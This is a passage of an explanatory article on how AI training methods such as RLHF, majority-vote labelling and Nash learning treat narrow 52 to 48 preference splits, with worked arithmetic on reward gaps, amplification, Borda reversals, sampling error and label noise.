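# How AI systems that aggregate human preferences should treat narrow majorities

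## What preference-aggregating AI does and when a majority is narrow

A preference-aggregating AI system turns the preferences of many people into one behaviour. For example, a chatbot gives the same default answer to users who would have liked different ones, and an assistant in a group chat books one table for nine people. The system does this through an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective choice or ranking. The rule is sometimes a plain vote, but often it is part of a training method that engineers regard as statistics. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) trace such aggregation throughout AI development, from collecting data to setting training objectives, and argue that developers usually combine conflicting preferences implicitly, if at all.

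The choice of aggregation rule seldom matters when nearly everyone agrees, but it matters a good deal when the majority is narrow. A majority is narrow when its margin is small enough, typically 52 to 48, that accounting for error, strength of feeling or the losing side's stakes could change the result.

### Four settings

Most people encounter preference aggregation in the default behaviour of a language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4. After initial training on internet text, a model may produce repetitive or harmful output, so the developer then trains it on people's judgments of what it writes. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman et al., 2024) describes this method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, as the main way OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google made their models more capable and controllable.

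The method has three steps. First, annotators read a prompt and two responses, and pick the response they prefer. Developers then use these choices to train a reward model, which learns to score responses by how strongly people are likely to prefer them. The more often annotators pick one response over another, the higher it should score relative to the other. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's policy, which is the probability it gives to each possible response, so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty usually limits how far the policy moves from its starting point. If the penalty is weak, a small difference in scores can become a large difference in how often the model gives each response.

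The usual version of this procedure assumes one true standard of quality, which annotators report with some noise. That is reasonable for arithmetic, but on a question of values, 48 annotators in 100 may disagree with the other 52 without anyone being mistaken. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that fitting a single reward then not only estimates quality but also settles the disagreement.

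The same problem is easier to see in an assistant that chooses for a small group. *Zest launches AI restaurant concierge for group chats* (Laguilles, 2026) describes software that people can add to a text conversation, where it weighs the participants' tastes, suggests restaurants and books a table. If five of nine friends want ramen and four want tapas, weighing their tastes could mean several things. The software uses up to two years of dining history as well as stated preferences, and where people have eaten may reflect price or distance as much as taste.

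Larger companies tried group assistants earlier and withdrew them. Microsoft launched a version of Copilot that could propose options and tally votes for up to 32 people (Microsoft, 2025), and OpenAI's group chats offered help with "finding a restaurant that fits everyone's tastes" (*Introducing group chats in ChatGPT*, 2025). OpenAI began winding down its product on July 9, 2026 (*Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*), and Microsoft began retiring its version on August 18 (*Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features*).

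Some developers have also asked the public what should go in the rulebooks they write for their models. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to compare their preferences with its rulebook, the Model Spec. Each participant ranked four responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably want different answers. An AI model then ranked the same responses by applying the Model Spec, and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. The researchers proposed changes to the text where the gaps were largest, and after internal review OpenAI adopted some, deferred some and rejected others. The work concentrated on preferences that the participants shared. OpenAI left disagreement among them, which would include a 52 to 48 split, to future research, remarking that on some matters "no single default will satisfy everyone".

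An earlier experiment did have a rule for divided opinion. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 1,002 US adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals, which produced 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes. The researchers sorted voters into two opinion groups based on their votes, then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so a statement needed the agreement of at least 72% of each group. This was a higher bar than a simple majority, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) characterises the process as a kind of majority rule. A statement that 52% of each group supported would have scored 0.52 × 0.52, or about 0.27, and been left out of the chatbot's principles. Users would still ask about the issue, and the model would answer in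 whatever way the rest of its training had made likely.

The remaining setting is a hypothetical AI system powerful enough to act for all of humanity. Suppose it could cool the planet by spreading reflective particles through the upper atmosphere, and 52% of the world's people want it to go ahead while 48% do not. Nobody could opt out of the change in climate the way a diner who dislikes the group's restaurant can stay at home or a chatbot user can switch to another product. If the system were strong enough, no government could stop it or reverse what it had done.

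### The vocabulary of collective choice

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups combine preferences into decisions. It starts with a preference profile, which lists what each person in the group prefers. Ordinal preferences show only which option a person prefers, while cardinal preferences also show by how much. Picking the better of two responses gives an ordinal preference. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) includes cardinal data from participants in OpenAI's public-input study. One prompt asked whether universal basic income would help the US economy. Besides ranking responses, participants rated criteria for a good answer from −10 to 10, where the sign showed whether they wanted the answer to meet the criterion and the size showed how much they cared.

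A majority is more than half of the people who express a preference. The margin is the larger side's share minus the smaller side's, so a 52 to 48 split has a margin of 4 percentage points, or 40 people in 1,000. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in head-to-head majority votes. Welfare is the total or average benefit to everyone affected, when benefits can be compared between people. Such comparisons require a common scale on which one person's gain can outweigh another's, which ordinal preferences do not provide.

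With two options, whichever has a majority is the Condorcet winner. With three there may be none, and then a great deal hangs on the rule. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with 23 voters:

| Voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Among 23 voters, A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8, so the majorities form a cycle. Instant runoff eliminates the option with the fewest first places and passes its votes to those voters' next choices. Here it removes C and then elects A by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs goes through the majorities from largest to smallest and drops any that would complete the cycle. It drops A's victory over B, so B wins and A comes last. The Borda rule ranks options by their Borda score, the average rate at which voters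 prefer an option to the others on offer. Each option is in 46 comparisons (23 voters, two rivals). C wins 25 of its comparisons, B 24 and A 20, so C comes first.

A majority of 12 votes out of 23 is narrow, at 52%. With the same voter preferences, that majority decides the result under instant runoff, but ranked pairs discards it.

### The example: 520 to 480

Suppose a chatbot has only two possible responses, A and B. Of 1,000 people, 520 prefer A and 480 prefer B. Each A supporter gains 1 unit of benefit if the system chooses A, and each B supporter gains 3 units if it chooses B. Nobody gains anything from the response they did not want. Suppose also that a unit means the same for everyone.

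Instant runoff, ranked pairs and the Borda rule all pick A, because with two options each rule picks the one more people prefer. None of them uses the 1s and 3s. Multiplying those numbers out is easy, but it is much harder to decide whether a system may act on the result and how anyone would learn the numbers.

### Why narrowness matters

A designer usually has only the counts, 520 and 480, without the units. Quite different populations could produce the same counts.

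A narrow majority, such as 520 people for response A and 480 for response B, may mean that hardly anyone cares which response is used. The two might differ only in whether the chatbot opens with a greeting, and people picked one because they had to choose. Either response will then do, and the designer's time is better used elsewhere. But the same split might reflect strong disagreement on both sides, for example over how to answer someone who asks whether abortion is wrong. Choosing A for everyone would then give nearly half the population an answer they strongly reject, so it is worth looking for a response both sides can accept, or letting users choose for themselves.

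A third possibility is that the count is wrong. Suppose 520 of 1,000 people prefer B, but 40 of them clicked on A because it came first on the screen. A is then recorded as the winner, 520 to 480. The remedy is better data, not a theory of fairness. Even if every click were accurate, 21 people changing sides would reverse the result, and decisions about whom to ask can easily shift the count by that much. OpenAI required participants to read English. Huang and colleagues screened out people who had no familiarity with generative AI, because pilots without the filter had produced poor data. Both choices are defensible, and either could reverse a 52 to 48 split.

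More data of the same kind will not distinguish the indifferent population from the divided one. Halpern and colleagues report that with a single comparison from each person the two look alike, since each response wins about half the time in both. Ratings help if the analyst keeps the spread. If 520 people rate a feature +1 and 480 rate it −1, the mean is 0.04. If they rate it +10 and −10, the mean is 0.4, which still looks like indifference on a scale from −10 to 10. The main scoring method of Hitzig and colleagues starts from the mean rating of each criterion and so risks hiding this kind of division, although they also released the fuller data, including conflicts, for others to analyse.

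### The decisions, in order

Designers and auditors of such a system need to settle eight questions. The order saves work because there is little point in debating how strongly the minority feels before checking that it is a minority.

1. What the system already does. An existing training method has some effect on a 52 to 48 split, whether or not anyone chose that effect.
2. What the count shows, given who answered, how many they were and what they saw on the screen.
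3. What the majority authorises. A mandate is the authority to pursue a course of action that people take a vote to give the winner, and 52% might justify a default setting without justifying anything harder to undo.
4. Intensity, or how strongly each person prefers one option to another.
5. Stakes, or how much the outcome in fact affects a person's interests or rights, whatever the person feels about it. People can be calm about a loss they have not seen coming.
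6. The threshold: whether a bare majority is enough, or whether the system should wait for a supermajority, a required level of support above one half.
7. Sharing. One response need not win everywhere and every time, and there may be a compromise that neither side ranked first.
8. Who chooses the rule.

If users leave the choice of rule to the model, the outcome can depend on which model they use. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) tested three language models on group recommendations in which two reasonable rules supported different actions. The models almost never committed to an action when users had explicitly kept the choice of rule for themselves, but committed every time when users had delegated it. In the delegated cases, the mix of outcomes varied from one model to another, although all three had applied both rules perfectly when told which one to use.

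## Finding out what the training method does with a 52 to 48 split

A designer can use simple arithmetic to work out most of what a training method does to a 52 to 48 split. Two teams could collect the same votes from the same 1,000 annotators, 520 for response A and 480 for response B, and release very different chatbots because they used different training methods. One chatbot might give A about half the time, while the other might give it nearly always.

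### The reward gap

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Each response y gets a score r(y), and the chance that an annotator prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable. It does so by minimising a loss, which adds up this term over all the comparisons:

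ln(1 + e^(−(r(preferred) − r(rejected))))

With 520 choices of A and 480 of B, the loss is lowest when the model predicts that A is chosen 52% of the time. The gap between the two scores is then ln(0.52/0.48), or about 0.08, which is appropriately small. Anyone with the two scores can recover the 52%, but not how much any of the people who chose A cared.

### From a small gap to a near-total win

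Reinforcement learning then trades reward off against the penalty for moving away from the base model (the language model as it stood before this stage). Halpern and colleagues give the policy that does best on this trade-off. Each response's probability is proportional to

base probability × e^(β × reward)

where β is the strength of optimisation. The weaker the penalty, the larger β. With two responses, training multiplies the odds of A over B by (0.52/0.48)^β.

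| β | Odds of A multiplied by | A's share if the base model gives it 50% | A's share if the base model gives it 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 52% | 11% |
| 10 | 2.23 | 69% | 20% |
| 50 | 55 | 98% | 86% |
| 100 | 2,994 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

If the base model is equally likely to give either response, the chatbot reproduces the 52 to 48 split at β = 1 and almost never gives the minority's response at β = 50. The reward model is equally accurate in every row, so an auditor who checked only the reward model would pass every chatbot.

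Real systems tend to fall in the lower rows. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual setting of β between 0.01 and 0.1. In that paper β is the weight on the penalty, the inverse of β here, so the range corresponds to a strength of 10 to 100. Papers use both conventions, so it is worth checking which one a training team means. In the paper's example, 80% of people prefer one response, and at a strength of 10 the model gives it 99.9999% of the time. A 52 to 48 split is exaggerated less at that strength, but at 100 the minority's response appears only about once in 3,000 replies.

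The last column of the table shows a different failure. If the base model rarely gives A, then at β = 10 the majority's response appears in only one reply in five. The main criticism in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) is that even a perfect reward model cannot make the policy match people's preferences if the base model leans one way. They drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, and compared the base model's probabilities for each. One response very often had nearly all the probability, whereas the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread.

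They suspect that length is the cause. A text's probability is a product with one factor for each word or word fragment, so it shrinks fast as the text gets longer. The problem may be smaller than this suggests for questions of value, since a position can be worded in many ways and its probability is the sum over all of them. Still, a designer should measure the base model's lean before attributing the result to the annotators.

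Researchers disagree about which part of the training objective causes the loss of variety. Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the cause in the pursuit of average reward itself, with the penalty merely holding it back. The formula gives some support to both. Without any penalty β is infinite, and even a 51% majority takes everything. But the penalty also does two jobs with one dial, keeping the policy close to the base model and keeping it varied, so a developer who loosens it to escape a bad base model loses variety too. (Methods that separate the two jobs belong with other ways of sharing the outcome.)

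Amplifying the majority's preference can correct mistakes when annotators disagree because of random error. In the dataset that Slocum and colleagues used for their chat experiments, annotators disagreed with one another 37% of the time, and the researchers attributed much of this to such error. But the method amplifies the majority's preference just as much when the disagreement is about values.

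Slocum and colleagues found some direct evidence of lost variety when they trained versions of Mistral-7B, another open model, with direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model but aims for the same policy. When they asked for 100 very short stories about a doctor and a relative, the trained model kept reusing the same name for the doctor. After training, the model's confidence also predicted its accuracy less well on multiple-choice questions. Weakening the amplification made responses more varied in meaning and viewpoint, but somewhat lower in quality. The study did not measure shares on a question that divides people 52 to 48, but its results are what one would expect if the arithmetic above were roughly right.

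### When the dataset keeps only the majority's choice

Some developers collect several judgments on each comparison and keep only the majority vote. Halpern and colleagues report that the developers of many prominent deployments do this because they consider the remaining disagreement noise. The dataset then records only that A beat B, so a 52% majority looks the same as a unanimous one.

As a result, the loss no longer reaches its lowest point at a gap of 0.08 but keeps falling as the gap grows, so the final gap depends on when early stopping or some other limit halts its growth. If the gap ends at 3, a model that started out equally likely to give A or B will give A in 95% of its replies, even at β = 1. If 21 of the 1,000 annotators had chosen B instead of A, it would give A in only 5%.

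With more than two responses, majority-vote labels turn training into Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majorities they win. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* and regard it as an improvement, because Copeland's rule always puts a Condorcet winner first. For narrow majorities, though, majority-vote labels have a serious drawback, because they discard the margin before training starts and no later choice of β can restore it. An auditor should ask early whether the individual labels still exist.

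### A third response can reverse the result

If the developer keeps every individual label and there are more than two responses, Bradley–Terry training ranks the responses by Borda score. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, although the central equation goes back to a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

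The proof starts at the minimum of the loss, where a response's predicted average win rate must equal its actual average win rate, because otherwise raising or lowering its reward would reduce the loss. The actual average win rate is the response's Borda score, and the predicted rate rises with its reward, so of any two responses, the one with the higher Borda score must have the higher reward. The proof assumes plenty of data and a reward model that can give each response any reward.

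Suppose the example also includes a response C, and 52% of annotators rank A over C over B while the other 48% rank C over B over A.

| Response | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 52% | 52% | 0.52 |
| B | 48% | – | 0% | 0.24 |
| C | 48% | 100% | – | 0.74 |

A beats both rivals, so it is the Condorcet winner, but C has the highest Borda score and gets the highest reward. If annotators compare each pair equally often, minimising the loss puts C's reward about 0.66 above A's. The fitted model then predicts that 66% of people prefer C to A, when 48% do. If the base model chooses the three options equally often, C gets 99.9% of replies at β = 10.

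Majority-vote labels would have put A first, because A wins two head-to-head comparisons and C wins only one. The same rankings from the same people produce opposite chatbots, depending on a preprocessing step that the developers may never discuss.

C is not obviously the wrong answer. Nobody ranks C last, while 48% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over depth of support, and report the long-standing criticism that it rewards blandness. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) notes that the rule respects unanimity but not pairwise majorities. Real reward models may not respect even unanimity, because they use one set of parameters to score everything. Halpern and colleagues present a proof that such a model can rank a response below one that every annotator likes less.

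The reversal also happens in practice, at least on a small scale. In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemma 2 2B to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 comparisons from a simulated population in which 60% preferred blue to red. With only these two colours to choose from, the trained model almost always said blue. The researchers then added green, which blue supporters ranked last and red supporters ranked second, above blue. The model now almost always said red, although no one's preference between red and blue had changed.

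### Near-duplicates

In the three-response example, everyone ranks B directly below C, as they would a clumsier wording of the same answer. Without B, A beats C by 52 to 48. Adding B puts the minority's answer ahead without changing anyone's mind, because that answer is then on the list twice.

The majority can do the same by adding A′, a clumsier version of A that everyone ranks directly below A. A's Borda score then rises to 0.68 and C's falls to 0.65, which puts A back in front. When the majority is this narrow, the number of versions of each answer can decide the result.

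The number of versions of each answer among the candidates is often accidental, because developers usually sample responses from the language model itself, which may phrase one answer in a dozen ways and another in only one or two. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours. It helps, but someone still has to decide how to measure closeness, which is more than a technical detail when two political answers differ by one qualifying clause.

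### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Another family of methods does not use a single score. Nash learning from human feedback trains a policy against a rival policy and rewards it for producing the response that more people would prefer. It aims for a policy that no rival can beat more than half the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues show that this target is a maximal lottery, a term from social choice theory for a set of probabilities over the options that no other set beats, on average, in majority comparisons.

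A maximal lottery spreads its probability across the options when the majorities form a cycle. In the earlier example with 23 voters, A beat B by 1 vote, B beat C by 3 and C beat A by 7. Each option's probability is then proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives A 3/11, B 7/11 and C 1/11. C came first under Borda but is the least likely to be chosen here.

A close vote does not produce the same sharing, though people sometimes expect it to. Suppose 50.1% prefer A to B. A policy that sometimes answers B will lose to one that always answers A slightly more often than it wins, so the only policy that no rival can beat is the one that always answers A. When there is a strict Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery puts all the probability on it, however narrow its majorities. In the three-response example, A would get all the probability.

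In practice, developers add a penalty for moving away from the base model here too, which softens the result. If the base model gives two responses equally often and people prefer A by 52 to 48, the trained model gives A 55% of the time with a penalty weight of 0.1 and 88% of the time with a weight of 0.01. The advantages of Nash learning include robustness to exact duplicates and the best available guarantee against welfare loss when nobody has recorded how strong people's preferences are. But a designer who chooses it to protect a 48% minority has misunderstood it.

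### Whether failing the majority test matters

Xiao and colleagues open their 2025 paper by asking why training by human feedback works so well if it can rank a Condorcet winner below another response. They answer that developers, to save money, usually have only one annotator judge each pair of responses. Every pair then has a recorded preference of 0% or 100%, so Borda and Copeland give the same ranking, and a Condorcet winner in the data comes first. They call this success "largely incidental" and warn that it may not last if developers start collecting several labels per pair.

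The theorem is sound, but it helps little when opinion divides 52 to 48, because the majority it protects is a single annotator. A randomly chosen annotator will prefer B 48% of the time, and training will then rank B first. Reward models generalise across prompts, so single labels on a thousand similar questions may well combine to approximate the true 52%. But the data then behave like many labels on one question, and the Borda problem presumably returns.

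Later work has not settled the matter. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports the Borda result alongside the one-annotator result. It also cites a proof that the chance of a majority cycle among some of the responses approaches 100% as the number of annotators grows. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, still describe the standard method as having "poor social choice guarantees". The result about cycles has limited bearing on narrow majorities, because two responses cannot form a cycle, and with more responses, one can still beat all the others even if some of those others form a cycle.

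For a designer facing a narrow majority, this dispute is probably less important than the size of β. The dispute is about which response gets the highest reward, whereas β affects how often people see the runner-up. Xiao and colleagues themselves say that when three people in five prefer one response, always giving that response ignores the other two, and they suggest giving it 60% of the time instead. A system can pass every majority test without ever showing the 48% the response they prefer.

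### A test to run

Published settings are only a rough guide to β in a particular system. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, and developers often stop training before the policy reaches its theoretical optimum. It is better to measure what the whole pipeline does. The colour experiment is convenient to copy because it needs only one prompt and 2,048 comparisons.

1. Pick a prompt with two short answers of equal length, and sample the base model to see how often it gives each.
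2. Build a series of datasets in which A wins 40%, 45%, 48%, 50%, 52%, 55% and 60% of the comparisons. Fix the counts exactly (1,065 to 983 for 52%). If a designer draws the labels at random instead, A will end up behind in roughly one such dataset in 30.
3. Mix each dataset into the ordinary training data and run the usual pipeline, with the same label processing, penalty and stopping point.
4. Sample 1,000 replies from each trained model, and plot A's share of the replies against its share of the labels.

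A diagonal line means the system reproduces the vote. An S-shaped curve means it amplifies majorities, and the slope in the middle is an estimate of β. If the base model favors neither answer, each percentage point of support above 50 adds about β points to A's share of replies, until the curve starts to flatten. At β = 10, 52% support should give A a little under 70% of replies. A sudden jump at 50% suggests that something in the pipeline is reducing labels to majority votes, or that β is very large. If the curve crosses the halfway mark somewhere other than at 50% support, the likely cause is the base model's lean.

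The designer should then repeat the 52% run with a slightly worse paraphrase of B among the responses, and have annotators compare all three pairs equally often. A's share of replies should stay about the same. If it falls sharply, the chatbot's answer depends on how many versions of B the annotators saw.

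## Testing what the count itself shows

A training pipeline acts on a 52 to 48 split among 1,000 people whether or not it reflects a real majority. It is worth checking that response A has a majority before debating what its 520 supporters may ask of the other 480 people. If A does have a majority, the designer still needs to know whether the vote is evidence that A is correct or only a record of what people want.

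### Sampling error

Suppose the 1,000 annotators are a random sample from a large population of users. If a share s of that population prefers A, the share preferring A in a sample of m people has mean s and variance s(1 − s)/m, a textbook result that *Judging with Confidence* (2025) applies to annotators. For 52% of 1,000 people, the standard error is √(0.52 × 0.48 / 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 49% to 55%, so a small majority of the population could prefer the other option.

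The result is still informative. If every value of s seemed equally plausible beforehand, there is now about a 90% chance that A has a true majority, which is plenty for choosing between two greetings.

Telling 52% from 50% at the usual 95% confidence level requires a margin of error of 2 points, which takes a sample of (1.96/0.02)² × 0.25, or about 2,400 people. But if the true share is exactly 52%, about half of all samples of that size will come out below 52%, and their intervals will include 50%. An 80% chance of detecting the majority requires about 4,900 people.

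Preference datasets rarely have nearly that many judgments per question. If five annotators vote 3 to 2 for A, the chance that most of the population prefers A is 42/64, or about 66%, again starting from a uniform prior. A single vote for A gives a higher chance, 75%, because a 3 to 2 vote is also evidence that the population is closely divided.

### Random label errors

People misread responses, click the wrong button or change their minds. Suppose each label has the same chance f of coming out the wrong way round. The recorded share for A is then

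s(1 − f) + (1 − s)f

and the recorded margin is the true margin multiplied by (1 − 2f). If random errors flip 40% of the labels, only a fifth of the margin survives, so a recorded 52% implies a true 60%.

| Labels flipped | How often the same person repeats an answer | True share behind a recorded 52% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 52% |
| 10% | 82% | 52.5% |
| 20% | 68% | 53.3% |
| 30% | 58% | 55% |
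| 40% | 52% | 60% |

The middle column can be used to estimate f, because two independent answers from one person agree with probability f² + (1 − f)². In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of chatbot responses after three days and preferred the same response as before in 68% of them. The rate was 58.6% where their original preference had been slight. These rates imply that about 20% of labels flip overall and 29% where the preference is weak. The sample is tiny, and some people may have moved to "about the same" rather than to the other side. Still, a flip rate of 40% looks pessimistic for most tasks, and a recorded 52% more plausibly corresponds to a true 53% to 55%.

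Correcting for flips also magnifies the sampling error. At a 40% flip rate, the interval of 49% to 55% widens to roughly 44% to 76%, while the chance that A has a majority stays at about 90%. Symmetric errors make the size of a majority harder to estimate, but on average they do not change which option has it.

Errors that are more common among one side's supporters can make an evenly split population appear to have a majority. If 8% of B's supporters and 4% of A's supporters pick the wrong response, the count will show 52% for A. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) treats the chance of a flip as depending on the content of each pair of responses, which is surely closer to the truth than one constant rate. It is therefore safer to ask a subset of people again, with the responses in the opposite order, than to trust the formula that assumes a constant rate.

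Training can improve a model's writing even when the preference labels are too inaccurate to settle a close vote, so good training results will not reveal the problem. In the experiments for *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), training still improved the models when 45% of the labels were wrong.

### Who answered, and which question

A large, careful count doesn't correct for a sample of 1,000 people who differ from the population. Suppose half of a chatbot's users are under 40, but 60% of the annotators are under 40 because younger people sign up for the work more often. If 60% of the younger group and 40% of the older group prefer A, the sample will show 52% for A even though users as a whole are evenly split.

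*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used the MultiPref dataset to measure how much the choice of annotators matters. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of its 10,461 pairs of responses. On the 2,885 pairs where both crowdworkers agreed and both experts agreed, the two groups preferred opposite responses 9.2% of the time. Those are presumably the easier pairs, so the rate on contested ones may be higher. Both groups still ranked the six models that wrote the responses in the same overall order. An auditor should not be reassured by a stable ranking, because the majority on a particular question can still change with the choice of annotators.

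Recruiting more people of the same kind does not help either. Vaccination surveys show this because their results can be checked against official records. In India, according to *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, a non-random survey with a median of 25,000 respondents overestimated uptake by 37 points on average, while a designed survey of about 2,700 was off by 14. Among 34 German surveys in *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data*, the median error was 9.8 points, and 29 missed by more than sampling error would explain. Some of those errors may come from false answers rather than from who took part. Whatever their cause, they are much larger than a 2-point lead, and most preferences have no official record to check against.

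The usual remedy is weighting. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) recommends identifying the traits that affect both who takes part and how they answer, then weighting annotators to match the population on those traits. In the age example, this would restore the even split, but weighting cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured.

Some respondents may not be people. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, discuss evidence that paid survey participants are having AI agents answer for them. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Copying or pasting doesn't prove AI use, but even a few AI answers could decide a close vote. If 960 people divide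 evenly between A and B and 40 agents all pick A, A wins 520 to 480.

The wording of the question can matter more than any of this. *How you word a poll question can have a large impact* (Morris, 2026) describes a US poll in which 76% supported a "path to citizenship" for undocumented immigrants and 45% supported "amnesty" for essentially the same people. Some of that 31-point gap may be rational, since a path may suggest conditions that amnesty does not. But a designer who asked only one of the questions would have found a majority that the other would have overturned.

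Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found a similar sensitivity among annotators who rated how harmful prompts were. When the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning, the scores differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases. In another dataset, one annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes, meaning opinions that people produce only because someone asked.

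Discarding inconsistent annotators is a decision about whose views count. The less consistent annotators of harmful prompts also tended to rate them as less harmful, and filtering out the most inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Neither the full nor the filtered set of annotators is obviously the right one, so it is more honest to report both results and treat a majority that depends on the filter as unresolved.

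### Two acceptable answers

A forced choice between two responses nearly always produces a winner, even when most people would be content with either. For *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), human annotators compared 120 pairs of answers and could call a tie. In 63% of disagreements between two annotators, one had called a tie and the other had preferred one answer. Without the tie option, some of those ties would have become votes against the other annotator's choice, and the annotators would have looked more divided than they were.

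Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, went further and dropped the comparison. They showed 20 Malaysian participants prompts on subjects such as religion, language and work, each with three AI-written responses, and asked whether each response was acceptable. Participants could accept all three or none. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts. On 85 of them (79%), two or more responses were each accepted by at least two judges. A method that keeps a single winner would have discarded the other responses that a majority accepted.

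Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. If each judgment had been an independent draw at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had more than one majority-supported response, so the observed 79% is unsurprising. The researchers argue that the discarded responses often reflected coherent cultural viewpoints. Some of the participants' written reasons fit that claim, but the 79% does not establish it. The researchers also acknowledge that 20 people cannot represent Malaysia. The study does support the simpler point that people often accept several answers when allowed to.

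A narrow majority can look like a deep division even when most people would accept either response. Suppose 850 of 1,000 people would accept either A or B, 80 would accept only A, and 70 would accept only B. If the 850 split 440 to 410 in favor of A when forced to choose, A wins by 520 to 480, although 930 people find A acceptable and 920 find B acceptable. Adding "both are fine" and "neither is" to the annotation screen would take almost no effort and would have revealed this.

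### When people are judging a fact

So far the count has served as an estimate of what a population prefers, but it can sometimes be evidence about something else, such as whether a response contains a medical error. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators may have: extending the designers' own judgment to new cases, supplying evidence about a fact, or exercising authority as representatives of the public. The role changes what a 52% majority means, but developers often leave it unstated.

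If annotators are supplying evidence about an objective fact, a result from the Marquis de Condorcet, the eighteenth-century French mathematician, tells the designer how confident to be. Suppose either A or B is correct, and each voter independently picks the correct one with probability p, which is above one half. If A is correct, the probability of 520 particular people voting for A and the other 480 for B is

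p^520 × (1 − p)^480

If B is correct, the 520 are the ones who erred, and the probability is

(1 − p)^520 × p^480

Dividing the first by the second cancels 480 factors of each kind and leaves (p/(1 − p))^40. The exponent is the absolute margin, meaning the number of votes for A minus the number for B. By Bayes's theorem,

posterior odds of A = prior odds of A × (p/(1 − p))^(absolute margin)

Condorcet's formula assumed even prior odds. List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, generalised it to any prior. Given p and the prior, the number of voters and the percentage on the winning side affect the result only through the absolute margin.

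| Votes | Share for A | Absolute margin | Confidence in A (p = 0.51, even prior odds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 to 48 | 52% | 4 | 54% |
| 12 to 0 | 100% | 12 | 62% |
| 507 to 493 | 50.7% | 14 | 64% |
| 520 to 480 | 52% | 40 | 83% |
| 5,200 to 4,800 | 52% | 400 | 99.99999% |

The comparison of 12 to 0 with 507 to 493 is List's. A unanimous jury of twelve is slightly weaker evidence than a hair's-breadth majority of a thousand, provided that all the voters are equally competent. (List draws a further conclusion about supermajorities that guard against the costlier of two errors.)

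The prior can easily outweigh a narrow majority. If other evidence had put the chance that A is correct at 10%, a 520 to 480 vote for A would raise it only to about 36%.

A designer seldom knows p either, but the vote is evidence about it, since 1,000 voters who were right 60% of the time would produce a majority of about 600. If every p between 50% and 100% starts out equally plausible, confidence in A is 90% after a vote of 520 to 480 and 65% after 52 to 48. The 90% matches the earlier chance of a true majority because the calculation is the same. The larger vote is still stronger evidence, but confidence no longer depends on the absolute margin alone.

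### Testing the assumptions

The last row of the table should raise doubts, because a belief held by 52% of 10,000 barely competent people doesn't justify being 99.99999% sure that it is true.

Independence is the usual culprit. Secret voting stops people copying one another, but it does not make their errors independent. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains, people who share evidence, concepts or distractions tend to be right together and wrong together. AI judges are an extreme case. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families label how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their errors. The average correlation was 0.39. A standard formula converts n votes with average correlation ρ into

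n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

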